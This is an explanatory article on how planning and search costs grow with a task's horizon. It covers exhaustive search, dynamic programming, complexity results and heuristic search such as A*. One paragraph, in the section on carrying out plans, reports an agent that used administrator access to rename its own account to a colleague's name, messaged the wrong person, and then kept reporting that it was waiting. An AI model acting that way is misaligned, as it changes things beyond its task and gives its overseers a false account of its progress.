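# How search and planning requirements grow with the length of a task's horizon

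## What is a task's horizon, and what does planning over it involve?

Planning means choosing a course of action by working out beforehand what the available actions would lead to. People plan when they arrange a journey, and a chess program plans when it compares lines of play. The difficulty depends heavily on the *task horizon*, the number of successive decisions or actions a task needs from start to finish. Each further decision multiplies the possible courses of action, so a task twice as long can require far more than twice as much planning. Psychologists and computer scientists study this growth with largely the same tool, tree search, which explores branching possibilities step by step. In their review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues describe tree search as the dominant framework for modelling how people plan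 and as similarly influential in artificial intelligence.

### The parts of a planning problem

*3.2 State Spaces*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), gives the standard way to describe a planning problem, such as how to get to a wedding abroad. A *state* holds everything needed to predict what an action will do and to tell whether the goal has been reached. For the wedding traveller, that means the date, the present location, the bookings made so far and the money left, but not the colour of the suitcase. An *action*, such as booking a flight or boarding a train, turns one state into another. The *goal* is a test that a state passes or fails. Here, the traveller must be at the wedding by noon on Saturday, with a room for the night and a ticket home. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from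 the starting state to a state that passes the test. The traveller may accept any such plan or insist on the cheapest.

The set of all states is the *state space*, and it gets large quickly. Thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether a train has a free seat or a hotel has confirmed, can distinguish $2^{30}$ states, more than a billion, as Poole and Mackworth point out in *1.5 Agent Design Space*.

The number of options at a decision is the *branching factor*, written *b*. The options form a *search tree* whose root is the starting state, with nothing booked. Each branch is a possible action and leads to a state with branches of its own. A plan is a path from the root to a state that passes the goal test. The same state can appear in many places in the tree. For example, booking the flight and then the hotel leaves the traveller in the same state as booking them in the reverse order.

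A plan is a fixed list of actions, and it works as long as each action has the expected effect. When effects are uncertain, the traveller needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. For example, the traveller might take the night train if the airline cancels the flight, and hire a car if the night train is full. Poole and Mackworth's example in *12.5 Decision Processes* is a robot on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in one of the three other directions otherwise. The probability that all 20 moves in a fixed list go as intended is therefore $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. A policy gives the robot an action wherever it ends up, but with four moves available on each of 100 squares, there are $4^{100}$, or roughly $10^{60}$, possible policies. The formal model for this example is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of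 the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition.

### How many courses of action there are

If a task has *N* decisions with *K* options at each, the number of different sequences is

$$K \times K \times \dots \times K = K^N.$$

Suppose the wedding trip takes 20 decisions and each offers 10 options. That makes $10^{20}$ sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need $10^{11}$ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to check them all. One more decision would raise that to 32,000 years. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only three more decisions in the same 3,200 years.

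The figure counts sequences, and a planner does not always have to consider all of them. On the ten-by-ten grid there are $4^{20}$ sequences of 20 attempted moves, about 1.1 trillion, but they cover only 100 squares, so a program that remembers where it has been can avoid repeating work. The count also matters only where decisions affect one another. The traveller's choices do, because the flight's arrival time determines how many hotel nights are needed, and a flight is worth little if the town has no rooms left. If the 20 choices were independent, the planner could pick the best of 10 options for each one and examine only 200 options in total.

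METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, makes the same distinction when it decides what counts as one long task. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

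### Four quantities that go by similar names

Writers on AI use "horizon" to mean several things, and they often treat the amount of text a language model can handle as if it were a horizon too.

| Quantity | What it describes | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | a task | decisions or actions |
| Time horizon | an AI system | human working time, at a stated success rate |
| Planning depth | a planner | steps looked ahead |
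| Context length | the text available to a language model at one time | tokens (words or pieces of words) |

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents (language models that act repeatedly through software tools), defines a task's horizon as a property of the task and its surroundings, regardless of who attempts it. A log of one agent's actions is therefore a poor measure of the horizon. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) instead counts the minimum number of effective actions that an optimal policy would need. By that measure, a simple task is still short even if an agent takes 50 actions and fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a twenty-operation task that takes an agent eighty operations because of repeated failures.

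Even the minimum number of actions depends on what counts as one action. In Poole and Mackworth's example, a dog that comes when called gets a treat almost at once if coming is a single action, but only after a long series of decisions if each paw placement is an action. Booking a flight could likewise be one action or thirty clicks. A task therefore has a definite horizon only after somebody has fixed the list of actions, and comparing the horizons of two tasks described at different levels of detail is close to meaningless. Wang and colleagues drop any single step count and call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on retaining information, keeping dependencies in order or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions. That definition seems right for studying failures, but calculating the size of a search still requires a step count, *N*.

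A task's length can also be measured in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's term *time horizon*. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to those times. The 50% time horizon is the human duration at which the curve passes through one half. In a METR note (2026), one of the paper's main authors explains that this figure stands for the amount of uninterrupted human labour that the system can replace half the time, and that the system itself is usually much faster. Many readers mistake the figure for the length of time that an AI system can work alone.

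A short task can involve many decisions, and a long one can involve few. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a program that plays a team video game in steps of 0.133 seconds, so 45 minutes of play contain about 20,000 steps. Someone who reads a lease for two hours and then decides whether to sign it has made one decision that matters. Even for a single task, where the time a person needs is fixed, the number of actions can vary with who does it. METR reports that AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people, in large part because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go where a person works by trial and revision, and they look fewer things up.

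*Planning depth* is how many steps ahead a planner looks before it acts. Poole and Mackworth call it the "planning horizon", which is easy to confuse with the length of the task. A commuter who walks home out of habit takes hundreds of steps without looking ahead, and a chess player may think five moves ahead whether the game has five moves left or fifty. A planner that looks only one step ahead is *greedy*, like a traveller who books the cheapest flight without checking that a bus meets it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) treats the step-by-step reasoning of language models as greedy, because the model picks the action that looks best at the current step, however many steps the task requires.

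Context length varies separately from a task's horizon, though it is the easiest of the four to mistake for it, because a language-model agent usually carries a record of everything it has done, which grows with every action. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, put *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, which fits into the 1.05 million that the language model GPT 5.6 Sol can take in at once. Answering a question about one sentence of the novel, with the whole book pasted in, is therefore a one-action task with a very long context. For the opposite case, they gave agents real faults in software projects to repair and frequently replaced the accumulated record with a shorter one. Performance may have suffered, but it did not collapse even when each context covered at most one action, which is enough to show that a task with many actions does not need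 a long context. Chen and colleagues distinguish both from long-term memory, since a model with a huge context may still start every session with nothing retained from earlier ones.

### What the requirements are counted in

No single unit measures everything planning requires. For a search program, the natural unit of work is the *node expansion*, which means taking one state in the search tree and generating every state one action away. In *3.5 Uninformed Search Strategies*, Poole and Mackworth give a small example in which a delivery robot looks for a route. The program expands the starting location into three paths, expands those into four longer ones, and has to expand these as well before any path reaches the destination. The program also needs memory to store the unfinished paths while it works on others, and it can run out of memory long before it runs out of time.

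For a system that learns by trial and error, the unit of effort is the *sample of experience*, which is one action tried and its result observed. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that a learner without a model of its surroundings responds quickly but needs past experience to draw on, while a planner with a model can work out good actions even in a state it has never met, though slowly and with a lot of computation. For language models the usual unit is the token, and the cost of a token depends on the length of the context. Belcak and colleagues found that, on three openly available models, each generated token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much when serving contexts of up to 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000. Longer contexts also take up more memory.

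### Finding a plan, carrying it out, and predicting the world

A long task can go wrong in three ways that call for different remedies. One is failing to find a plan, and $K^N$ measures the size of that problem. State-space search isolates it by assuming that the planner knows the whole state space, always knows which state it is in, knows exactly what each action does and can recognise the goal. A sliding-tile puzzle meets these assumptions, so anyone who has found the solution only has to push the tiles.

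An agent can fail to carry out a plan even when the plan is short and obvious enough to find without searching through billions of sequences. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. The agent, logged in as an administrator, changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions. The two actions that mattered were the renaming and the misdirected message, which were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent.

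Searching more or planning more carefully does not make the world easier to predict. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock observes that planning theorists have traditionally assumed that the planner has all the relevant knowledge at the outset and that nothing important happens except through the planner's own actions. But airlines cancel flights and hotels fill up, and a traveller who searches last year's timetable exhaustively may still end up with a plan that does not work this year. Chen and colleagues tie the value of a complete advance plan to how predictable the surroundings are, since the plan helps only if the initial conditions still hold when its later steps are due. If the surroundings change unpredictably, the traveller needs a policy or has to stop and replan along the way.

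Experiments can control for one of these difficulties while testing another. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* gives its agents full information about the state, what each action leads to and how good the result is before they act, so any failure cannot be due to unpredictability in the environment.

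## How fast does exhaustive search grow with the number of steps?

A planner that has only a starting state, a list of available actions and a goal test can do little except try sequences of actions until one reaches the goal. This is called exhaustive search, or brute-force search. The amount of computation it needs is easy to calculate and is the baseline that cleverer methods have to improve on.

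### Searching a tree layer by layer

Let *d* be the number of steps in the shortest plan. *Breadth-first search* expands the starting state, then every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and continues until it generates a state that passes the goal test. The first layer of the tree holds *b* states, the second $b^2$, and so on, so the search may have to generate

$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - b}{b - 1}$$

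states. With 10 options at each decision and a plan of six steps, that makes 1,111,110 states, a million of them in the last layer. The last layer always outweighs all the earlier ones together, so the total is never more than twice $b^d$. Computer scientists write this as $O(b^d)$, "of order $b^d$", which ignores constant factors.

At *b* = 10, a tenfold increase in computation therefore extends the search by one step. With two options at each decision it adds about 3.3 steps, and with a hundred it adds half a step.

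Breadth-first search usually runs out of memory before it runs out of time, because it has to store a whole layer of at least $b^{d-1}$ states to generate the next one. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, calls this memory requirement the method's most critical drawback. In his example, a machine that generates a million states a minute and has room for a million fills its memory in one minute.

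*Depth-first search* needs far less memory. It follows a single path down to a depth chosen beforehand, then backs up to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. It stores only the current path, so memory grows in proportion to *d*. But the search misses the plan if the chosen depth is too small, and it wastes time and may return a needlessly long plan if the depth is too large.

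*Iterative deepening* removes the guess. It runs a depth-first search to depth one, throws the results away, starts again to depth two, and so on. This looks wasteful, since it generates the first layer *d* times and the second layer *d* − 1 times. But the layers that it repeats most often are the small ones:

$$b^d + 2b^{d-1} + 3b^{d-2} + \dots + d\,b \;<\; \frac{b^d}{(1 - 1/b)^2}.$$

With 10 options at each of six steps, iterative deepening generates 1,234,560 nodes, 11% more than breadth-first search, and stores only one path at a time. With two options per step, repeating the shallower searches about doubles the work.

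Korf also proves that no brute-force search of a tree can do better than order $b^d$. There are $b^d$ states at depth *d*, and without other information, a search that skips any of them could miss the only solution. Doing better takes extra knowledge, such as an estimate of the remaining distance or a good place to divide the task.

### Searching from both ends

One kind of extra knowledge is a complete description of the goal state. A program can then search forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet in the middle. Each covers only half the distance, so the cost is about

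$$2 \cdot b^{d/2}.$$

The saving is enormous. At a billion states per second and 10 options per decision, the times are roughly as follows.

| Steps in the plan | Time from one end | Time from both ends |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 seconds | 0.00002 seconds |
| 12 | 17 minutes | 0.002 seconds |
| 16 | 116 days | 0.2 seconds |
| 20 | 3,200 years | 20 seconds |
| 40 | $3 \times 10^{23}$ years | 6,300 years |

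Searching from both ends roughly doubles the length of plan that can be found, but the last row shows that the growth is still exponential. The program also has to store one of the two layers where the searches meet, which is ten billion states for a 20-step plan.

Korf used the method on Rubik's Cube, where each position leads to about 13.5 new ones on average. There are about 2.7 trillion sequences of 11 moves, but a search of five moves from one end and six from the other generates only about 6.5 million positions in its deepest layers. His program found solutions of up to 11 moves on an early-1980s computer.

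The cube suits the method because it has a single known goal position and every move can be undone. The wedding trip from the previous section has neither property. Thousands of different bookings would get the traveller to the ceremony on time, so there is no single state to search back from, and some bookings can't be undone because the tickets are non-refundable.

### When many paths lead to the same state

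The $b^d$ count includes every path, even when several lead to the same place. Suppose 31 towns lie in a row, with two roads between each town and the next. There are $2^{30}$ routes from the first town to the last, more than a billion, but a breadth-first search that keeps a list of the towns it has reached finishes after 30 short steps. Korf points out that depth-first search takes exponential time on a map like this, and iterative deepening has the same weakness, because neither keeps a record of where it has been. Keeping no record saves memory, but the search can take much longer.

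*Dynamic programming* uses the overlap systematically by working out the best action once for each combination of state and number of remaining steps, then reusing the answer for every path that leads there. This is safe because a state, by definition, contains everything that matters for the future.

The standard version for uncertain outcomes is *value iteration*, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. Let $V_n(s)$ be the highest total reward that a planner can expect from state *s* with *n* steps left. If a reward counts the same however late it comes, the recurrence that Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, analyse becomes

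$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_0(s) = 0.$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action *a*, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. With two steps left, the program adds each action's immediate reward to the average value of the states that action may lead to, using the values it computed in the previous pass. It continues this way, with one pass for each step.

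Each pass evaluates every action in every state, so the number of evaluations is

$$\text{horizon} \times \text{states} \times \text{actions}.$$

For the robot on the 10-by-10 grid, with four possible moves and a horizon of 20, finding an optimal policy takes 20 × 100 × 4 = 8,000 evaluations, each of which adds up four possible outcomes. Doubling the horizon to 40 moves doubles the work to 16,000 evaluations, while the number of move sequences grows about a trillionfold.

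Each evaluation takes more computation when an action can lead to many states. If any action might lead to any state, each evaluation must sum a term for every state. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) gives a count on the order of actions × states² operations for a very similar pass in another algorithm.

More processors don't necessarily help much, because they can work on different states at the same time but each pass needs the results of the one before. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that highly parallel methods probably cannot avoid this limit when outcomes are uncertain. One way to avoid it when every outcome is certain is to find the best two-step route between every pair of states, join these into four-step routes, and keep doubling, so that 1,024 steps take only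 ten rounds.

Even linear growth becomes a problem when the horizon is extremely long. Value iteration makes a billion passes for a horizon of a billion steps, though that number takes only ten digits to write down. Balaji and colleagues proved that, for any method, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the horizon. This result hardly matters for a task of a few thousand steps.

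### The number of states has an exponent of its own

Dynamic programming takes the horizon out of the exponent, but it usually puts another quantity there, such as the number of facts that describe the state. Since *n* yes-or-no facts can distinguish $2^n$ states, each extra fact doubles the work. Suppose the wedding trip has 20 decisions, 10 options at each and 30 relevant facts. Value iteration then needs about 200 billion evaluations, which take less than four minutes at a billion per second. With 60 facts, it would take more than 7,000 years at the same rate.

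The exponent reflects the way planners normally describe problems, without listing every state. In STRIPS, an influential planning language named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a state is a list of the facts that are true. An action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can work, and *effects*, the facts that it makes true or false. For instance, to move block C from block A to the table, C must be on A and have nothing on top of it. Afterwards, C is on the table, A is clear, and C is no longer on A.

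Bylander (1994) calculates in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that a propositional STRIPS problem with *m* blocks needs $m^2 + m$ facts. Ten blocks need 110 facts, which allow about $10^{33}$ combinations. Most of these are impossible, since a block cannot rest on two others at once, and a program that generates states as it reaches them never has to deal with the impossible ones. But the number of possible arrangements still grows quickly, from 501 with five blocks to about 59 million with ten.

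### What the hardness results mean

These growth rates are for particular algorithms, but Bylander's main theorem is evidence that no algorithm can avoid such growth in every case. He proved that *plan existence*, the problem of deciding whether a given STRIPS description has any plan that reaches the goal, is *PSPACE-complete*.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows like $n^2$ or $n^3$ rather than $2^n$, where $n$ is the size of the problem's description. The hardest problems in the class are called PSPACE-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

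The proof that modest memory is enough starts by limiting how long a plan needs to be. With *n* facts there are $2^n$ states, so a plan of $2^n$ steps or more must visit some state twice. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter plan, so if any plan exists, there is one with fewer than $2^n$ steps. To find it, a program can pick a possible halfway state and check whether one plan of half the length reaches that state and another leads from there to the goal. It checks each half in the same way until only single actions remain. For 30 facts this takes about 30 levels of halving, and the program stores only a few states per level, or a few thousand bits in total. But it may have to try a billion halfway states at every level, so the running time is astronomical.

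To prove that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE, Bylander turned an arbitrary computation into a planning problem. Some facts record which symbol is in each cell of the computer's memory, others record where the computation has got to, and three actions reproduce each step. The goal can be reached exactly when the computation ends in "yes". A planner that solved all such problems quickly could therefore quickly answer any question that a computer can settle in modest memory. The proof works even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

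A plan can also be expensive just because it is long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and *n* discs of different sizes, the player has to transfer the whole stack to another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other *n* − 1 discs must all be on the spare peg. Getting them there takes $T(n-1)$ moves, the largest disc takes one, and putting the others back on top takes $T(n-1)$ again:

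$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1, \qquad T(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \quad T(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

In the Tower of Hanoi, an extra disc adds three facts to the puzzle's description, one for each peg it might be on, but roughly doubles the length of the shortest plan. Ten discs take 1,023 moves. With 64 discs, a player making one move a second would need about 585 billion years.

The puzzle also shows that a long task can need little search. With up to three legal moves at each point, there could be as many as $10^{488}$ sequences of 1,023 moves, but ten discs have only $3^{10}$ = 59,049 arrangements, which a computer can search in a fraction of a second. For 64 discs, no search is needed because the recurrence gives the method, although writing out the moves takes time exponential in the number of discs.

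Incomplete information makes planning hard in a different way. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the planner can only partly observe its current state. Their problems list every state explicitly, so the difficulty does not come from a short description of a vast state space.

The difficulty under partial observation comes from the number of possible histories. Suppose the grid robot cannot see its position and can sense only whether it has just hit a wall. After 20 moves there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sensor records, and each might call for a different next move. If the robot could see its square, it would need a table of only 2,000 entries, one for each square at each of the 20 stages. Partial observation can therefore make the table grow exponentially with the horizon again. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis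 also showed that an agent with partial observation probably cannot carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited preparation. If the robot has no sensor at all, the problem is easier but still NP-complete, which means that checking a proposed solution is quick but nobody has a fast general way to find one.

### Planning without visiting every state

When the state space is too large for dynamic programming, a planner can compute only its next action instead of a complete policy. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) shows how to do this with a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward.

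From the present state, their program tries each of *k* actions *C* times in the simulator. It does the same from each of the resulting states, and continues to a planning depth of *H*. It then works backwards through the tree, averaging over the *C* samples of each action and keeping the value of the best action at each state. Finally it takes the best action at the root, observes where that leads, and starts again. The number of simulator calls per decision is of order

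$$(kC)^H.$$

The number of states does not appear in the formula. With four actions, ten samples of each and a planning depth of five, the cost is about 100 million calls, whether the world has a hundred states or infinitely many. This works because choosing an action does not require an accurate picture of everything that might happen. Ten samples reveal little about which of a million next states are likely, but they can give a usable estimate of the average value. (The proof requires far more than ten, which makes the real guarantee much more expensive.)

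The number of calls grows exponentially with the planning depth. In this example, going from five steps to ten raises it from $10^8$ to $10^{16}$. How deep the program must search depends on how much later rewards count. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, a reward 44 steps away is worth less than 1% of an immediate one, and a planner can ignore most rewards beyond that point. If each step reduces the value by only 1%, it takes 459 steps to fall below 1%. With forty branches per state, exhaustive search to either depth is far from practical.

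Kearns and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the computation. Since later rewards count for less, the program can take fewer samples deeper in the tree. This cuts the running time to roughly its square root, halving the exponent much as searching from both ends does. The program can also merge copies of the same state that appear at the same depth. If only $N_0$ states are reachable, the tree then has at most about $N_0 \times H$ nodes, so its size grows linearly with $H$, as in dynamic programming.

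They also prove, with essentially Korf's argument, that exponential growth is unavoidable for any planner that has only a simulator and must do well on every problem. Their example is a binary tree of depth $H$ with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf and none elsewhere. Nothing on the way down indicates where that leaf is, so the planner needs on the order of $2^H$ simulator calls to find it.

### What worst cases imply for ordinary tasks

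If plan existence is PSPACE-complete, then (on the usual assumption) no algorithm solves every STRIPS problem quickly. This hardness result is about the whole class of problems, so it doesn't show that any particular problem is hard, or even that most are. Bylander cites his later result that most plan-existence problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. That is only limited reassurance, since randomly generated problems may look nothing like the ones people face.

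Some planning problems need almost no search despite an enormous state space. Stacking blocks, in a slightly modified form, belongs to a class that Bylander proves easy. The planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block, or 200 moves for a hundred blocks. Finding the *shortest* plan for the same blocks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Much of the difficulty of planning comes from insisting on the best plan, and Korf remarks that most applications don't need one.

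The theorems rule out a planner that is fully general, always right and always fast. Bylander considers restricting the planning language until every problem in it is easy, but concludes that the language would then be useless for most interesting tasks. A fast planner therefore has to use features of the particular problem, such as a goal it can approach gradually or parts it can solve separately. Some everyday problems have no such features. A six-digit combination lock has a million combinations, and if it gives no feedback until all the digits are right, a thief who knows nothing about the owner can only try them one by one.

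## How much search can a good heuristic save?

If a six-digit lock clicked whenever a digit was right, a thief would need at most 60 tries instead of up to a million. Information about how close a state is to the goal can remove almost all of the search. A *heuristic*, written *h*, provides this information by estimating the remaining cost from a state to the goal.

### A* search

The standard algorithm for finding the cheapest plan with a heuristic is *A\** (pronounced "A star"). For every state *s* that the program reaches, it adds two numbers:

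$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s).$$

Here $g(s)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to *s*, and $h(s)$ is the estimated cost from *s* to the goal. The program always expands the state with the lowest *f* and stops when that state passes the goal test.

Suppose the wedding traveller wants the shortest drive, and the program uses straight-line distance to the venue as *h*. Roads lead from home to three towns. Ashby is 40 km away by road and 100 km from the venue in a straight line, so its *f* is 140. Barton's *f* is 30 + 130 = 160, and Cawley, which lies in the wrong direction, has an *f* of 20 + 155 = 175. The program expands Ashby first and finds a winding 130 km road to the venue, for a total of 170. It can't stop yet, because a route through Barton might be as short as 160. It then expands Barton and finds a 135 km road to the venue, for a total of 165. This is lower than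 Cawley's 175, so the program stops without expanding Cawley.

Stopping is safe because a road is never shorter than a straight line, so every route through Cawley is at least 175 km long. A heuristic that never overestimates is called *admissible*, and with one, A* always returns a shortest route. If *h* is zero everywhere and all steps are the same length, A* is breadth-first search. If *h* is exact, the program can reach the goal without exploring other routes.

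Most heuristics fall somewhere between these extremes, and the *effective branching factor* measures where. It is the branching factor $b^*$ of a uniform tree that has the same depth as the plan and contains as many states as the program generated:

$$N = b^* + (b^*)^2 + \dots + (b^*)^d.$$

A program that generates 1,000 states to find a 20-step plan has an effective branching factor ($b^*$) of about 1.32, even if each state offers ten options. A thousand states is far fewer than the $10^{20}$ possible 20-step sequences, but the number needed still grows exponentially with plan length. At the same $b^*$, finding a 100-step plan would require generating trillions of states.

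In 1997 Korf became the first to find shortest solutions to randomly scrambled Rubik's Cubes with a general-purpose search program. He used a version of iterative deepening that cuts off a path when its *f* value, the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves remaining, exceeds a limit. The estimates came from a large precomputed table. According to a workshop paper in the *HSDIP proceedings*, he also conjectured that the number of expansions is inversely related to the size of the table, so that doubling the table would halve the search. But each additional move in the solution multiplies the number of positions by about 13, so the table would have to grow thirteenfold to keep the search the same size.

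### When an accurate estimate is enough

Two results from 1977 suggested that a sufficiently accurate heuristic avoids exponential growth in search. Ira Pohl proved that if *h* is never wrong by more than a constant, the number of nodes A* expands grows only linearly with the length of the plan. John Gaschnig found that the growth is still polynomial when the error grows with the logarithm of the remaining distance.

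The reasoning is easiest to see in a tree where a wrong turn can only be corrected by going back. A state *k* steps off the right path then belongs to a plan that is at least 2*k* steps too long. If *h* is too low by at most *c*, A* abandons the wrong turn after about *c*/2 steps. It may do this at each of the *d* steps along the right path, so the total is at most of order

$$d \cdot b^{c/2}.$$

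With *b* = 10 options per step, a plan of *d* = 20 steps and a heuristic error of *c* = 4, the search needs about 2,000 expansions. If *c* grows with the logarithm of *d*, then $b^{c/2}$ is a power of *d*, which gives Gaschnig's result. If *c* is a fixed percentage of *d*, then $b^{c/2}$ grows exponentially with *d*.

Real planning heuristics tend to have errors of this last kind or worse. In *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, Helmert and Mattmüller (2008) analysed several common heuristics on standard test problems. The better ones usually gave estimates proportional to the true cost, while others could be too low by arbitrarily large factors.

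Pohl's and Gaschnig's proofs also assume a single goal state and only one path to each state. Helmert and Röger (2008) point out in *How Good is Almost Perfect?* that all the common planning benchmarks violate the one-path assumption, and they work out what happens without it.

### Almost perfect heuristics and exponential search

Helmert and Röger considered a heuristic equal to the true remaining cost minus a small constant *c*, or zero if that would be negative. They counted the states whose *f* is below the cost of the best plan. A* must expand all of these, because any of them might lead to a cheaper plan. The count is therefore the minimum number of expansions for any algorithm that relies only on expanding states and on admissible estimates.

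In the first test problem, Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. It picks up two balls one at a time, moves, puts them down one at a time and goes back. Each pair therefore takes six steps, except the last, which takes five because the robot doesn't return. The table gives the minimum number of expansions with a heuristic that underestimates the remaining number of steps by one.

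| Balls | Steps in the shortest plan | Minimum expansions | Growth per added step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 125 | |
| 6 | 17 | 925 | 40% |
| 8 | 23 | 5,885 | 36% |
| 10 | 29 | 34,301 | 34% |
| 12 | 35 | 188,413 | 33% |
| 14 | 41 | 991,229 | 32% |
| 16 | 47 | 5,046,269 | 31% |

Over the whole range, each additional step raises the minimum number of expansions by about 34%. According to Helmert and Röger's formula, this rate falls slowly towards 26% but never below it. The largest of the 20 standard tasks has 42 balls and a shortest plan of 125 steps, and by the same formula it needs at least two quadrillion expansions.

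The cause is the number of equally good plans. The robot can start with any two of the 16 balls, continue with any two of the rest, and still finish in 47 steps. After four trips, any 8 of the 16 balls might be in the second room, which makes 12,870 possible states, all on optimal plans. About half of all reachable states lie on some optimal plan. The shortest plan through each of these takes 47 steps, but a heuristic that is one too low gives 46, so A* cannot finish until it has checked that none of them leads to a 46-step plan. If the error is three or more, A* must also check states on slightly longer plans, and it expands all but 34 of the 10,092,544 reachable states. It is then no better than a breadth-first search that skips states it has already visited.

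Miconic is a lift problem. In the version that Helmert and Röger analyse, one passenger waits on every floor but the lowest, and all of them want to go to the lowest. Each passenger can be waiting, in the lift or delivered, so with *n* passengers and *n* + 1 floors there are $3^n(n+1)$ states. An extra passenger adds two steps to the plan and more than triples the number of states. The lift can collect people in any order, and making an early delivery adds a few steps. With ten passengers and a heuristic that is off by four steps, A* must expand 98% of the states to find a 22-step plan.

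In their Blocksworld example, a robot arm has to move the top block of a tower to the bottom and leave the rest in the same order. It must take the tower apart and rebuild it, but it can set the other blocks down in any number of temporary piles, and every grouping leads to an equally short plan. The number of groupings grows faster than exponentially with the number of blocks. With 15 blocks, the shortest plan has 56 steps, and a heuristic that is off by one step forces at least 103 million expansions.

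These are families of problems chosen for analysis, and some of the competition's own tasks needed less search. One Blocksworld task with a 30-step plan needed only 411 expansions at an error of one and 21,135 at an error of five, though Helmert and Röger call the Blocksworld data less conclusive. But their assumption about the heuristic's accuracy is very generous. For the benchmarks where finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, a fast way to compute an almost perfect heuristic would imply that P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

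Treating the balls as interchangeable solves Gripper, which a better estimate can't do. The program then only has to track how many balls are in each room and in the robot's arms, so the work grows as a low power of the number of balls. Techniques other than better estimates have also helped with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. A program called Rolling Stone solved 5 of 90 standard puzzles with basic heuristic search and 57 after its designers added techniques specific to the game.

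### Accepting any valid plan

Helmert and Röger argue that the main difficulty of optimal planning is proving that no shorter plan exists. Their hypothetical heuristic, whose estimate is one step too low everywhere, supports this. It still ranks the next states almost perfectly, so a program that always moved to the successor with the lowest estimate would reach the Gripper goal in 47 steps with hardly any search. A* expands five million states on the same task because it must rule out a 46-step plan.

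Planners that accept any valid plan don't have to prove that no cheaper one exists. *Greedy best-first search*, for instance, expands the state with the lowest *h* and ignores the cost so far. Two of the best optimal planners of 2008 could solve no more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks within reasonable time and memory, and breadth-first search solved the same 8 quickly. FF, which doesn't have to find the shortest plan, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Its estimate comes from a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false. In that version of Gripper, a ball that the robot has carried to the second room is also still in the first.

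A valid plan can be much longer than necessary. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner ran several planners on 50 Gripper tasks. FF's plans averaged 76 steps and took an average of 0.03 seconds to find, while some other planners' plans averaged 101 steps. This difference would be expected if the robot carried one ball at a time instead of two, which takes four actions per ball rather than three. A plan that is a third too long could be unacceptable if each step were a surgical procedure or a rocket burn.

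### Problems with small width

Lipovetzky and Geffner also found a way to search quickly without estimating the distance to the goal. Their program, *Iterated Width*, is a breadth-first search that discards any state that contains nothing new. The first round keeps only states in which some fact is true for the first time. If that fails, the second round also keeps states in which some *pair* of facts is true together for the first time, the third round does the same for triples, and so on. With *n* facts, round *w* keeps at most on the order of $n^w$ states, however long the plan is.

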